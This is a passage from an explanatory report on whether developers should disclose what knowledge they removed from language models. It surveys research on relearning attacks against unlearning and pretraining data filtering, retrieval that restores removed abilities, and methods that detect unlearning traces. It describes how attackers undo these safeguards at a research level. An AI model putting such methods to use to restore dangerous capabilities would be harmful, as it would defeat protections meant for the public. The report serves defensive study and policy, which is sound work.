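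Chen, Hsieh and colleagues used this idea in a method that deletes weights important to the forgotten subject and unimportant to everything else. Under the combined training that took RMU to 0.755, their model reached only 0.195. A model that had never seen the invented authors reached 0.082. Their model also scored lower on general ability, at 0.56 against 0.66 for RMU. A more aggressive version kept accuracy on WMDP's hacking questions near 42 percent after training on retained text, compared with 58 percent for the original model, but it also lowered the score on a general knowledge test by 12 points. They don't report accuracy on the hacking questions after training on target text. Facts about the invented authors are also recently added knowledge, the kind Deeb and Roger found easier to remove.

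A model can also look resistant to relearning because it is damaged. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes relearning tests on eleven unlearned models, with accuracy averaged over the biology and hacking parts of WMDP. Models that had lost the target knowledge but kept their general behavior regained a lot of accuracy, 27 percentage points for RMU and 30 for a variant of it. Some others regained little, but only because their general behavior had already collapsed, leaving them too damaged to be useful.

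Other recent defenses slow relearning even when the attacker has text on the target. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports a test on WMDP's biology questions. After training on samples of the forgotten text, a model unlearned by a standard method answered 63 percent of the questions correctly. With the new defense added, it answered 36 percent correctly, still above the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. The method in *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) reduced recovery from both target text and ordinary instructions, but recovery still increased with the share of target text. The method in *BLADE* (2026) worked well when users rephrased their questions but did worse when someone retrained the model on the forgotten data.

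A more drastic approach is to abandon the old weights. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), researchers made a model forget, then trained a new one to imitate it. The new model learned the original's outward behavior, including the gaps, but never had the knowledge still hidden in its weights, and it resisted relearning much better than the original. Training a second model makes this considerably more expensive than ordinary unlearning.

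Developers can also suppress knowledge during pretraining. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tested this on models of up to about a billion parameters, using medicine as a stand-in for the knowledge a developer would want to remove. They measured how much medical text each model needed to match one trained on unfiltered data. At the largest size, a filtered model needed 0.10 million tokens. Applying RMU to the filtered model after pretraining raised this only to 0.15 million, while combining filtering with repeated suppression during pretraining raised it to 2.09 million. That is about twenty times the amount needed with filtering alone, but it is still only about 0.01 percent of the text used in pretraining, and further training eventually undid every method they tested.

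It is hard to name a single best method from these results. *TamperBench* (2026) describes a crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation in the field, because studies use different attacks, assumptions and measures. Developers provide little evidence. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* identifies gpt-oss as the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it against hostile fine-tuning before release. As of late 2026, unlearning can slow relearning, sometimes by a lot, but no published method has been shown to hold against a determined attacker who has text about the removed topic.

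### What a disclosure would add

If a model is protected by ordinary unlearning, disclosing what was removed helps an attacker very little, however detailed the disclosure. The weights still contain the knowledge, and the attacker's training text only has to bring it out. The attacker therefore hardly needs good data, which O'Brien and colleagues suspected is the hardest thing for an attacker to get. Even the complete set of removed documents would mainly reduce the computing needed, unless the attacker simply wanted to read them. Keeping the target secret therefore protects the model against almost nobody.

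None of these experiments directly tested whether secrecy helps, though. The researchers always knew what the model had forgotten, and they had to know this to measure whether the model had recovered it. An attacker who trains a model on unrelated text still has to know what to ask it afterward. Someone who already wants particular information knows what to ask, and an unlearned model may carry traces of what its developer removed. Secrecy might matter for a person with no definite plan, for whom a published list would be an attention hazard.

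The argument also weakens as unlearning improves. If training on retained or unrelated text no longer restores the removed knowledge, the attacker has to find text on the target, and information about the target becomes useful. Knowing only the topic would still rarely help, but detailed criteria for what was removed, or the documents themselves, could. A developer with stronger unlearning therefore has more reason to be careful about publishing the criteria or documents than one whose unlearning can be undone with unrelated text.

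*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that even a model that has lost all information about a subject can relearn it quickly, because the general knowledge it keeps may make the subject easy to learn. Such a model would pass Deeb and Roger's test, but an attacker with the right text could still teach it the subject again. An attacker could also teach the subject to a model that never saw the material, although O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering resisted attack longer than safeguards added after training.

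A model can also recover its test score without recovering a usable ability. Most of the scores come from multiple-choice questions, short factual answers or measures of how well a model predicts a text. Hu and colleagues easily restored the multiple-choice answers of a model unlearned with RMU, but could not effectively get it to complete sentences about the same material. Deeb and Roger tested separate facts and say that their method does not cover skills such as programming, where learning one part helps with the next. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, models that had caught up at predicting medical text still did worse on medical questions than models protected by filtering alone.

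Someone planning serious harm would need explanations that are correct and complete over many steps, and no study here shows that training on unrelated text restores a model's ability to give them. If unrelated text brings back only the easier part of the removed knowledge, an attacker would need good material on the removed subject to recover the rest. A detailed disclosure of what was removed could then help the attacker more than the recovered scores suggest.

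## If the data was filtered before training, does knowing the target help?

Knowing the target probably helps an attacker more with filtering than with unlearning. An unlearned model still holds much of the knowledge, so almost any further training can bring some of it back. A filtered model never learned the material, so an attacker has to supply it. In the main experiment on filtering, further training on unrelated text restored nothing, while training on text about the removed subject restored part of the lost ability. Naming the topic does little to provide an attacker with suitable text, but more detailed disclosures could make that text easier to find or include it. How much this would help is uncertain, partly because research from 2026 suggests that capable models need less text than the first results implied.

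### The Deep Ignorance models

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtered and unfiltered models with 6.9 billion parameters each, which is small by current standards. They trained each model on 550 billion tokens of text, stopping there because the unfiltered one could by then answer about half of the biology questions in WMDP, the public test of proxy knowledge. For the filtered models, they repeated a little of the remaining text to replace the removed documents, which were about one in twelve under the stricter filter.

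The team had trouble measuring what the model didn't know, because some of WMDP's biology questions can be answered without knowing biology. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. For nearly a third of the questions, three other language models all chose the correct answer without seeing the question. The team dropped those questions and kept the remaining 868. For a second, harder test, they hid the list of options and checked which of the four answers the model rated as most probable.

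| Model | Removed subject, options shown | Removed subject, options hidden | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Stricter filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Milder filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the answer options were hidden. They did somewhat better than guessing when the options were shown, perhaps because a model that knows ordinary biology can still rule out some wrong answers.

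Filtering barely reduced general ability. On average across four tests of knowledge, common sense and reading, the model with the stricter filter scored half a point below the unfiltered model, and the one with the milder filter scored nearly two points above it. Almost all of that gain came from a single reading test, so it is weak evidence that filtering improves a model. To check whether the filtered models did worse on the removed subject only because they had less practice at exams, the team gave the unfiltered model and a filtered one extra practice on other subjects. Both improved by about two points on the removed subject, so the gap between them did not change.

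### Unrelated text and text about the target

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to undo their own filter. They first trained the filtered models further on Wikipedia articles unrelated to the removed subject, and the models' scores on that subject did not rise. For comparison, the team had protected an unfiltered model with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal response to a chosen subject. Training on the same articles quickly undid that protection. Unrelated text also brought out knowledge in the unlearning experiments, but it can do so only when the knowledge is already in the weights.

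Next they trained the models on about 300 million tokens of scientific papers on the removed subject, roughly the length of two thousand books. Circuit breaking failed after a small fraction of this training. The filtered models improved but still scored noticeably below the unfiltered one. The team surveyed earlier work and found no report of a longer attack of this kind on a language model with more than a billion parameters. They called the filter resistant rather than robust. They did not expect it to withstand training on unlimited good text, but hoped it would be enough against "data-scarce actors."

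These two trials are the closest the research comes to comparing an attacker who knows nothing about the removed material with one who knows everything. The second attacker had more than any of the five levels of disclosure would provide. The papers came from the WMDP collection, which had also guided the filter's design and was the kind of material the exam questions came from. In the cake company's case, this attacker would have a tidy set of the removed recipes and would also have seen the cookbooks from which the examiner took the questions. The difference between the trials shows that having the target text matters a great deal, but even with this advantage, the second attacker recovered only part of the ability.

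The partial recovery may overstate or understate how much an attacker could restore. In a separate experiment, O'Brien and colleagues trained models on deliberately false documents about the subject, hoping to make the true facts harder to learn. This training often raised the filtered models' scores instead. The team suspects that text resembling biology writing made the models better at guessing on biology exams. If so, some of the improvement from the genuine papers may also have come from better guessing rather than knowledge. But the team also acknowledged that a different attack would probably have recovered more from their models.

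Filtering has also worked better for some subjects than for others. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a survey that O'Brien helped to write, describes lasting effects when developers removed whole fields of science or engineering, but much weaker effects for narrow scientific topics. One attempt to filter data for gpt-oss had little effect. The filters that work best seem to be broad, and disclosing the name of a broad field gives an attacker very little direction. The name of a narrow topic would give more, but a filter that narrow may not be protecting much.

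### Is good data the bottleneck?

The cost of computing is unlikely to stop anyone who has come this far. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one run like those O'Brien's team carried out would cost about $50 in rented computing. None of those runs brought a filtered model back to the level of the unfiltered one, so $50 is the price of a partial recovery, although Maiwald and colleagues describe it as the price of reversing the filter. A longer run would cost more, though still not much.

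That leaves good training text as the more likely obstacle, as O'Brien and colleagues argued, citing the $200,000 cost of WMDP. But their argument depends on how the effort put into a collection relates to what a model learns from it, which they admit nobody understands well. If a model would learn nearly as much from hastily gathered papers as from a carefully chosen set, the cost of WMDP is a poor guide to the cost of an attack. The study's results don't settle this, because every trial with genuine text on the target used the same expert-chosen collection.

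An attack may well cost less than $200,000. That figure also covered the exam questions, and language models can now do much of the reading and sorting that people were once paid to do. O'Brien's team already used one to label some of its data. But WMDP covers knowledge that its makers considered safe enough to ask about in public. Dangerous knowledge may be harder to find in writing, be mixed with mistakes, or depend partly on laboratory experience that nobody has written down, so the argument is more convincing for some subjects than for others.

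If data is the bottleneck for some subject, an attacker has to find documents and then judge which are accurate and useful. The first two levels of disclosure leave nearly all of that work to do. Detailed criteria would help more with finding documents, especially if specialists decided what to filter.

The filtering tools could save an attacker even more work. In *Deep Ignorance*, a language model compiled the filter's list of 6,178 terms from documents in the WMDP collection, and the classifier was trained partly on the same expert-chosen papers. Anyone who obtains such a classifier gets some of that paid judgment for free. But the classifier only recognizes a subject. A classifier for layer cakes would give a high score to a recipe that works and to one whose cake collapses in the oven, so an attacker would still have to work out which documents are correct.

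How much the removed documents would help an attacker depends on how well the developer has sorted them. The stricter filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed about 35 million documents from pretraining, while the WMDP collection on the same subject contains 24,453. In the team's checks on labeled examples, the word list caught 98 percent of the documents on the target, but in the more varied of two checks, more than half of what it caught was something else. The harmless share would be larger in ordinary web text, where the target is much rarer. If a company published everything its filter removed, the useful documents would be mixed in with millions of others. A short file of documents that experts had confirmed as dangerous would help an attacker far more, even though both releases would count as the fifth level.

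### How much text does a filtered model need?

Collecting training text could be a serious obstacle for an attacker if a model needed thousands of books to relearn a subject. The fewer books it needed, the smaller the obstacle would be, and the less useful a ready-made collection. Several studies from 2026 bear on this, and most found that filtered models caught up sooner than the *Deep Ignorance* models had.

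Rathi and Radford filtered medical text from the training data of models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, then trained the models on medical articles until they predicted such articles as well as an unfiltered model did. The largest model needed 1.5 times as much text after document filtering as after RMU, and 13 times as much after token filtering, which removes individual tokens instead of whole documents. Both kinds of filtering therefore protected better than RMU, but document filtering's advantage was far smaller than the tenfold or greater advantage that O'Brien and colleagues found over their own comparison methods. Larger models also needed less text to catch up, relative to the amount they were pretrained on.

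The best recent result for defenders comes from DETER, the method of repeated suppression during pretraining that Glarou and Jaggi published in November 2026. A model can still learn some medicine from the text that remains after filtering. So at intervals during pretraining, DETER runs the training in reverse on the most medical of the removed documents, while ordinary training continues on everything else. The table shows how much medical text each model then needed to catch up with an unfiltered one, as a multiple of the amount needed after document filtering alone.

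| Model size (parameters) | Token filtering | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with DETER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.3 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| 224 million | 1.5 | 1.4 | 4.1 |
| 521 million | 1.5 | 1.4 | 13.5 |
| 1.03 billion | 2.2 | 1.5 | 20.4 |

DETER's advantage grew quickly with model size, while RMU's hardly changed. DETER did some damage to the models' knowledge of biology, the closest subject they were supposed to keep, but affected general text very little. Glarou and Jaggi have not shown that the trend continues in larger models or holds for dangerous subjects.

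Even the largest DETER model needed only a small amount of data to catch up, the equivalent of perhaps twenty books. O'Brien's models had not caught up after two thousand, but the two teams measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi tested how well a model predicted medical articles, and a model can improve at that partly by learning how journal articles are written. O'Brien and colleagues asked their models questions about facts. The DETER models were also much smaller, and the two studies filtered different subjects.

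DETER makes disclosure slightly more of a concern. It increases the amount of text an attacker needs, which makes a ready-made collection more valuable. It also requires the developer to set aside the documents most clearly about the target, so a developer who used the method on a dangerous subject would have the kind of well-sorted collection that would help an attacker most.

A study from the same month gives a reason to doubt that data will remain scarce enough to matter. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) asked how much of a skill a model learns from examples of that skill and how much from other data. In some experiments, they trained models only on chess games in which nobody was ever in check, then showed them positions with a check on the board. Among the legal replies, these models ranked the player's actual move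 first in 65 to 68 percent of games, compared with 68 to 71 percent for models with ordinary training. The models trained without checks were clearly worse at telling legal replies from illegal ones, but they had learned much of the skill from the rest of the game.

They also trained a seven-billion-parameter model on text from which they had filtered nearly all material on the programming language Rust. It predicted Rust-specific terms with 52 percent accuracy, compared with 76 percent for an unfiltered model. When the researchers resumed training on unfiltered text, the model closed half of that gap with 2.1 percent of the text that the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy. At first, 18 percent of the short Rust programs it wrote compiled, meaning a computer could turn them into working form. That share later rose to 37 percent, close to the unfiltered model's 41 percent.

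The most important finding for filtering is that models needed less training to catch up as they improved in general. In one test, the researchers left the capitals of countries in the text but did not train the model to predict them. The model failed to reach the target score when they started training it on the capitals early in its development, but when they started at the end, it needed 1 to 2 percent of the text a new model would have needed. By then it also learned the true capitals with a twelfth of the text it needed for a scrambled list, which suggests that it had already learned much of what connects a country with its capital. Marosi and Antal conclude that filtering delays an ability, and that models need less training to make up the delay as they get better.

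This weakens the argument about data but does not refute it. Marosi and Antal point out that O'Brien's 300 million tokens equaled only 0.055 percent of those models' pretraining data, whereas their own Rust model received up to 13 percent. The comparison is a little unfair, because only about 0.2 percent of that text was Rust. In all their experiments, the model also needed genuine examples of the missing skill. Filtering was much harder to undo than forgetting, since chess models that had never learned the skill needed 5 to 20 times as much text as models that had learned it and then lost it.

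One of the chess results suggests that knowing the exact target helps an attacker more than knowing the general topic. When a knight gives check, no piece can block it, so the player has to capture the knight or move the king. The researchers trained a model on replies to knight checks, and it became much better at answering other knight checks but slightly worse in positions where blocking was the only legal reply. Both skills belong to the topic "getting out of check," but examples of one did not teach the other. If the same is true of dangerous subjects, an attacker who knows only the topic could easily collect the wrong examples, and a developer's exact filtering criteria would be more useful to them than an announcement of the topic.

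Results from biology are broadly similar. Maiwald and colleagues found that, once they had the excluded data, they could fully restore text-like prediction of the excluded proteins for less than $80 of computing, even in their largest protein model. Larger models cost more to restore because, although they learned faster, they had more to catch up on. For this kind of prediction, the models depended on data from the excluded group itself and did not readily make up for its absence with data from related groups. The researchers see this as an argument for controlling access to data as well as to models.

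Some developers of genome models have said publicly what they excluded from training. Scale Labs' *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* reports that further training could in some cases quickly recover excluded knowledge. Maiwald and colleagues caution that nobody knows how well an unfiltered version of one such model would have performed, so it is unclear what share of the excluded knowledge further training recovered.

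### Giving the model the text to read

An attacker may not need to train the model. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of papers on the removed subject. They designed the questions to be hard for a layperson but easy for anyone who had the abstract. The filtered models did little better than guessing without the abstracts, but when given the right abstract, they did almost as well as the unfiltered model.

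This was an easy test of retrieval, because the models always received the correct passage and nothing else. A real search also returns irrelevant and mistaken pages, and answering a question about an abstract is much simpler than working through a long technical problem. But the result shows that filtering leaves a model's ability to read about the subject largely intact. Circuit breaking damaged that ability, which is why O'Brien and colleagues recommend combining it with filtering. No defense in the study withstood an attacker who both trained the model and gave it the text.

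The paper responds in a footnote that a model with a search tool offers little extra help in such a case, because a person could use the same tool and read the page themselves. This is a fair point about a model that only repeats a document, but it is much less convincing when the model can explain the document, adapt it to a new situation or carry out part of the work.

Kyle O'Brien, one of the study's two lead authors, now shares that doubt. In 2026 O'Brien warned that filtering alone is not enough to make open-weight models safe, because attackers can still train them on relevant data or give them that data to read. O'Brien also regretted judging the matter by the chatbots of 2025. O'Brien is an experienced programmer who can write code without help, yet still gets enormous help from AI agents that run experiments day and night. By the same reasoning, a person who could read a dangerous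 paper unaided might still get a great deal of help from a model that reads it too. According to a survey O'Brien helped write, enough training on enough data can undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make the process burdensome.

### Naming topics and naming documents

Retrieval increases the advantage of having the removed documents over knowing only their topic. A model needs a fair amount of text to learn a subject through training, but it may need only one retrieved page to answer a question. An attacker who obtained a file of the removed documents could use it the same day without training anything, while one who knew only the topic would still have to find text for the model to read.

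A developer could also give documents away by listing their titles or web addresses. If the removed pages are public, such a list is nearly as useful as the pages themselves, because anyone can fetch them. It therefore belongs at the fifth level with the documents, even though it may look like a harmless record of the filtering. So do even a few real examples published to illustrate a rule, if each one is a useful document. To avoid this, a developer can illustrate its criteria with invented examples or with examples from a harmless subject.

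However, naming a topic is not always safe. Attackers learn nothing new from hearing that a developer filtered out weapons in general, but a developer might also remove a specialized technique that few people outside the field had connected with harm. Publishing just the name of that technique could save an attacker a long search or create an attention hazard. The distinction between topics and documents works well when the topic is broad and already known to be dangerous.

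As with unlearning, the evidence is indirect, because none of these studies varied what the attacker was told. The cases a developer has to decide about all fall between the Wikipedia articles and the expert-chosen papers in *Deep Ignorance*. To test them, researchers could give several teams the same budget and the same model, with a harmless subject filtered out. They would tell some teams only the topic and others the criteria or the word list, and each team would have to find its own text. Comparing the teams' results would directly measure how much each additional level of detail helps.

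## Could a developer keep the removed topics secret?

A developer probably couldn't keep broad topics secret. Companies already publish lists of the dangers that worry them, and anyone can question a downloaded model and notice where its answers are unusually weak. The exact rule for removal, the filter's tools and the removed documents are much harder to work out from a model, so keeping those secret still gives some protection.

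### What is already public

Many AI companies publish a safety framework, a document that names the dangers they test for and what they will do if a model becomes too capable. According to Bengio and colleagues' summary of twelve frameworks, all but Cohere's name biological or chemical weapons, and all but Naver's name hacking or malicious software. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that companies typically monitor two to four areas, chosen from weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control over AI. An attacker could guess from these frameworks what a company would filter, even if the company said nothing about its training data.

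The guess would be rough, because a framework doesn't show which safeguard a company uses against which danger. The company may rely on refusals for one danger and filtering for another, and some dangers, such as an AI escaping human control, are not bodies of knowledge that a filter could easily remove. The categories are also very broad. "Biological weapons" covers many techniques, and a filter might target only some of them.

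Outsiders can use public tests to narrow down which topics were removed. Anyone can run WMDP on an open-weight model and compare the result with its score for general knowledge. If the model scored close to chance on biology but normally on general knowledge, as in *Deep Ignorance*, many people would suspect a filter. O'Brien and colleagues also released an unfiltered model, but a company would usually release only the filtered one, so outsiders would have to compare it with other companies' models, which differ in size, training and much else.

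A weak filter is hard to detect by testing the model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still far better at hacking than its predecessor, and people know about the removal because Moonshot announced it, as Constantin reported. The better a filter works, the more clearly a test will show the gap, so a developer will have trouble hiding a topic that was removed effectively.

Tests also cover only subjects that somebody has thought to test. If a developer removed an obscure technique from the training data, no public test would reveal the gap, and an outsider would have to think of the technique before asking the model about it.

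### What perfect forgetting would mean

Unlearning can give a developer away in another manner, because the procedure itself may leave signs in the model. The formal definition of unlearning explains why. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, a paper on how loosely researchers use the word, set it out as follows. Let D be all the training data, F the part the model should forget, and R everything else. Training involves chance, so training on R many times would produce a range of slightly different models. Unlearning is exact if its results follow the same probabilities as that range:

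L(Θ′) = L(Θ_R)

Here Θ′ is the unlearned model, Θ_R is a model trained from scratch on R, and L denotes each model's probability distribution. Developers can rarely achieve this with large models, so most researchers settle for an approximate version, in which the distance between the two distributions stays below a chosen limit.

A common measure of that distance comes from privacy research. For any test an observer applies, the chance of a positive result with one kind of model may be at most e^ε times the chance with the other, plus a small allowance δ. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, a test that raises an alarm for 10 percent of models that never saw the data could raise it for at most about 11 percent of the unlearned ones, so the observer would learn almost nothing from an alarm. *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (2025) describes the same idea as a game borrowed from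 cryptography, in which an adversary tries to tell an unlearned model from a control model.

This standard is stricter than Deeb and Roger's, which required only that the weights hold no information about the forgotten answer. A model could meet their standard and still show signs of having been altered, even if no one could recover the answer from it.

Most unlearning methods for language models don't produce anything like Θ_R. Besides the suppressing and scrambling methods, Yoon, Jun and No describe some that teach a model to say it doesn't know. By contrast, a model that had never read a recipe for a layer cake would probably still offer one, pieced together from what it knew about sponge and icing, and would get parts of it right. A score on the forgotten subject far below that of such an ignorant model is therefore a sign of tampering, though researchers often treat the lowest possible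 score as the best result.

Filtering does not have this problem. A model trained from scratch on filtered data is Θ_R, the model that unlearning is meant to approximate. Nobody altered it after training, so it has no traces of alteration. Outsiders can discover that it lacks knowledge of layer cakes, but they can't tell from the model alone whether the developer removed the recipes or never collected any.

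### Traces of unlearning

Experiments show that current unlearning methods leave detectable traces. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) could tell with over 90 percent accuracy whether a model had undergone unlearning, even when it was asked only about unrelated subjects. Larger models showed stronger signs. The experiments included a model with 34 billion parameters and used WMDP as the forgotten material, so they come fairly close to the case of dangerous knowledge. Unlearning was easier to detect from the model's internal activity than from the text of its answers, but outsiders can examine that activity freely only if the weights are open.

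This result is mainly about whether a developer used unlearning, which corresponds to the first level of disclosure. Chen, Pal and colleagues also found that answers about the forgotten subject stood out clearly from other answers. Someone who suspected a particular subject could therefore confirm it, which is easier than discovering it from scratch.

Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, tried to find the forgotten item itself. They made each copy of a seven-billion-parameter model forget one question and its answer, then tried to pick out that question from a list of five. With access to the weights, they succeeded 99 percent of the time. A language model given only the text of the answers was right 22.5 percent of the time, barely better than the 20 percent expected from guessing. In a harder trial, they searched 2,878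 questions about well-known people and found the right one for 90 percent of the models they tried.

The highest figures probably overstate the risk because they depended on how the team had stored its changes to the model. A company releasing a finished product would not have to store its changes that way. Without that advantage, the team picked the right question out of five only about 35 to 40 percent of the time.

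Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026) had more success using only the models' outputs. In *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, they identified the forgotten subjects in models of seven and eight billion parameters that had learned to refuse questions about them. The two results are compatible, because an unexpected refusal is easier to distinguish from ordinary ignorance than a plausible wrong answer is.

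It is uncertain how far these findings extend to the models that matter most. Deepak and colleagues lacked the computing power to test models larger than seven billion parameters, and removing a single fact about an author is very different from removing a whole field of weapons research. A larger removal may be easier to detect, since the signs of removal grew clearer when a model had forgotten twenty items instead of one. But none of these experiments tested models whose developers had filtered the data before training. Outsiders studying such a model can rely only on gaps in its knowledge, and none of these teams tested how much those gaps would reveal in a large model.

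### Comparing a model before and after

Privacy researchers have studied a related leak since 2020. When a company updates its model after a person asks it to delete a record, an observer who has both versions can compare them to learn about that record. Average salaries can leak information in the same way. If ten employees earn $50,000 on average, and the average falls to $48,000 when one of them leaves, that person must have earned $68,000, though neither average alone reveals anyone's salary.

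*When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2020) reported the first experiments of this kind on machine learning. On five real-world datasets, comparing the two versions could show that a particular record had been in the original training data, in several cases more reliably than the usual attack on one model. *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (Bertran, Tang and colleagues, 2024) recovered whole deleted records, almost perfectly for linear regression, a method so simple that people might not have expected it to leak anything. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) found that having both versions also makes it easier to tell whose data the company kept, which can expose people who never asked for a deletion.

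Exact unlearning, which means retraining a model from scratch without the deleted data, does not guarantee that what was removed stays secret. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* describes an attack on language models retrained this way, in cases where outsiders could use both the old and new versions. The formal definition of exact unlearning covers only the final model, so meeting it gives no protection against someone who kept the old one.

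Comparing two versions of a model helps an attacker less with dangerous knowledge, though, than with private records, because an attacker who has the earlier version already has a model that knows the removed material. What the comparison reveals matters more if the company offered the earlier version only through its own interface and screened its answers. Even then, successive products usually differ by a lot of new training, which would make the effect of one removal hard to isolate, whereas the privacy experiments compared versions that differed mainly in the deleted records.

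### From a topic to the documents

An outsider who finds that the cake company's model gives suspiciously poor answers about layer cakes still doesn't know the company's criteria. Some of the gaps may come from harmless text that the filter removed by mistake, and the model may be able to reconstruct some forbidden material from the remaining recipes. Many different rules would produce roughly the same gaps. The word list is even harder to infer, since "ganache" and "crumb coat" would catch many of the same recipes and the model's answers would not show which term the company had used.

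Outsiders would have even more trouble identifying the documents. Telling whether a particular document was in a model's training data is called membership inference, and it works poorly on language models. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested one of the strongest methods on models of up to a billion parameters. In practical settings, its AUC stayed below 0.7. AUC is the chance that the method ranks a training document above one the model wasn't trained on, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They also warned that findings from strong attacks in simplified settings don't carry over to today's large models.

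Even a perfect test of whether a document was in the training data would not give an attacker the missing text, because the attacker must already have the document to test it. A document's absence also wouldn't prove that the developer had removed it, since every training collection leaves out most of what people have written. Documents removed by a filter never affected the model's weights, so nobody can extract them from the model.

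### When outsiders guess wrong

A gap in a model's knowledge can also have a cause other than deliberate removal. In November 2022, Stability AI released version 2 of Stable Diffusion, a downloadable model that makes pictures from written descriptions. Users noticed that it no longer imitated the artist Greg Rutkowski, who had spoken out against such copying, and some suspected that the company had removed artists' work from the training data. The company's founder, Emad Mostaque, denied this, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. He said the company had replaced the component that relates words to images, and that the new component's training data lacked the many artists and celebrities in the old one's.

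In the same release, the company did filter out nude images. Users therefore found two gaps and could not tell from the pictures that only one came from a filter. They had to rely on the company's explanation, which not everyone found complete. In *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology is like a sprint*, Meyer (2022) thought it reasonable to assume that the company also wanted to avoid lawsuits.

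People have made similar guesses about language models. After OpenAI released gpt-oss, the blogger Sean Goedecke bet that the company had trained it on heavily filtered or machine-written text. VentureBeat reported speculation that OpenAI had used mostly machine-written text to avoid safety problems, and that this had made the model worse. OpenAI's model card describes the biology filter but also a focus on science, technology and coding, which could explain weaknesses in other subjects just as well.

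An attacker who wants particular knowledge loses little by guessing wrongly why a model lacks it. Mostaque told users they could restore the artists by training the model further, although by this account nobody had filtered them out.

The cause of a gap matters more to someone who doesn't yet know which subjects are dangerous and hopes to learn this from the developer's choices. The gaps themselves are a poor guide, because a language model has many and most probably exist because little text on the subject was available. An official list would identify the deliberate gaps, and for narrow subjects this may be the most useful information such a person could get from it.

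### What silence still protects

A developer that declines to say "we filtered out biological weapons" conceals very little. Its safety framework probably names the danger already, and public tests will reveal the gap if the filter works. It would also be unwise to rely on a filter that protected people only until someone guessed its topic, since a long-standing principle of computer security is that a system's safety should not depend on keeping its design secret. The first level of disclosure and the broad form of the second therefore reveal almost nothing that could have been kept secret.

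A developer can keep a narrow topic secret if few people know it is dangerous, because outsiders would struggle to tell whether the gap in the model's knowledge was deliberate or accidental. The developer can instead name the wider field, which outsiders would have guessed was filtered anyway.

A developer can keep its filtering criteria more secret than the topics it removed. Outsiders can question the model to find roughly where its knowledge is missing, but the answers let them only approximate the rule and don't reveal why specialists chose it. Word lists, classifiers and removed documents stay almost entirely secret as long as the developer keeps them on its own machines, where outsiders are more likely to steal them than to infer them. If the removed documents are already on the public web, the developer can keep secret only which ones it removed.

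## What has computer security learned from publishing weaknesses?

Security specialists have found that publishing a weakness in software usually helps users in the long run, as long as someone can fix the weakness and the fix reaches them. Even then, attacks often increase after publication. These lessons apply only partly to filters on training data, because a filter is not a flaw and a developer can't repair copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

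### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers. The best known is that a cipher should remain secure even if an enemy steals its design. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) recounts how Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later shortened this to "The enemy knows the system being used." Users of such a cipher need to protect only the key, a short secret that they can choose at random and replace at any time.

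Door locks work much the same way. A burglar can buy a common lock and take it apart, but that doesn't open anyone else's door. If a tenant loses a key, a locksmith can change the lock in minutes. Replacing a whole design would take far longer, and too many people know a widely used design for it to stay secret.

The removed documents are the closest thing a filter has to a key, since anyone who has them can train the model on them or give them to it to read. Unlike a key, though, the developer can't replace them after a theft, because the facts in them stay true. If they came from the public web, the developer doesn't have the only copy. The word list and the classifier belong to the filter's design, because an attacker who obtained them would know how the developer sorted the text but would still lack the text.

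Kerckhoffs's principle still provides a useful test, which assumes that an attacker knows everything about a safeguard except the removed text. A filter passes if the attacker still has to do most of the work of finding good material. Ordinary unlearning fails because unrelated text can often restore the knowledge.

### Relying on secrecy and merely keeping it

Specialists use "security by obscurity" as a term of disapproval for protecting a system by hiding how it works. Hall and colleagues concede that if two systems are equally well built, attackers will have more trouble with the one they know nothing about. But making secrecy the main protection is dangerous because the owner may wrongly feel safe. A hidden system also tends to become weaker than an open one over the years because fewer people look for its mistakes.

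Hall and colleagues add that the principle doesn't require publishing every detail. A developer whose filter works even when people know its topic can therefore keep the word list private without practicing security by obscurity in the bad sense. Kerckhoffs was writing about what a system should depend on, which is a different question from what its owner should publish, though people sometimes use the slogan as if it settled the matter in favor of publishing everything.

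Hall and colleagues think AI could usefully adopt three habits from security. One is threat modeling, which means stating which attackers a system should withstand and which it should not. They find that AI researchers are better at stating the former than the latter. Developers who filter training data might state that the model will not resist someone who supplies relevant documents. That would correct a false impression without telling an attacker much, since the experiments on retrieval are already public.

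Security practitioners also invite strangers to look for faults. Many companies pay for reports of flaws, and the American standards agency NIST chooses new encryption methods through public competitions in which every entrant must publish its full design. Hall and colleagues cite the security writer Bruce Schneier, who cautions that openness helps only if people study the code and its makers promptly fix any flaws found. They also note that AI companies' terms of service often forbid or discourage this kind of study.

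Encryption and AI also both require trust, because most people can't judge an encryption method or an AI model for themselves and often can't avoid using one. They depend on specialists to examine these systems for them, so openness can benefit people who never read what a company publishes.

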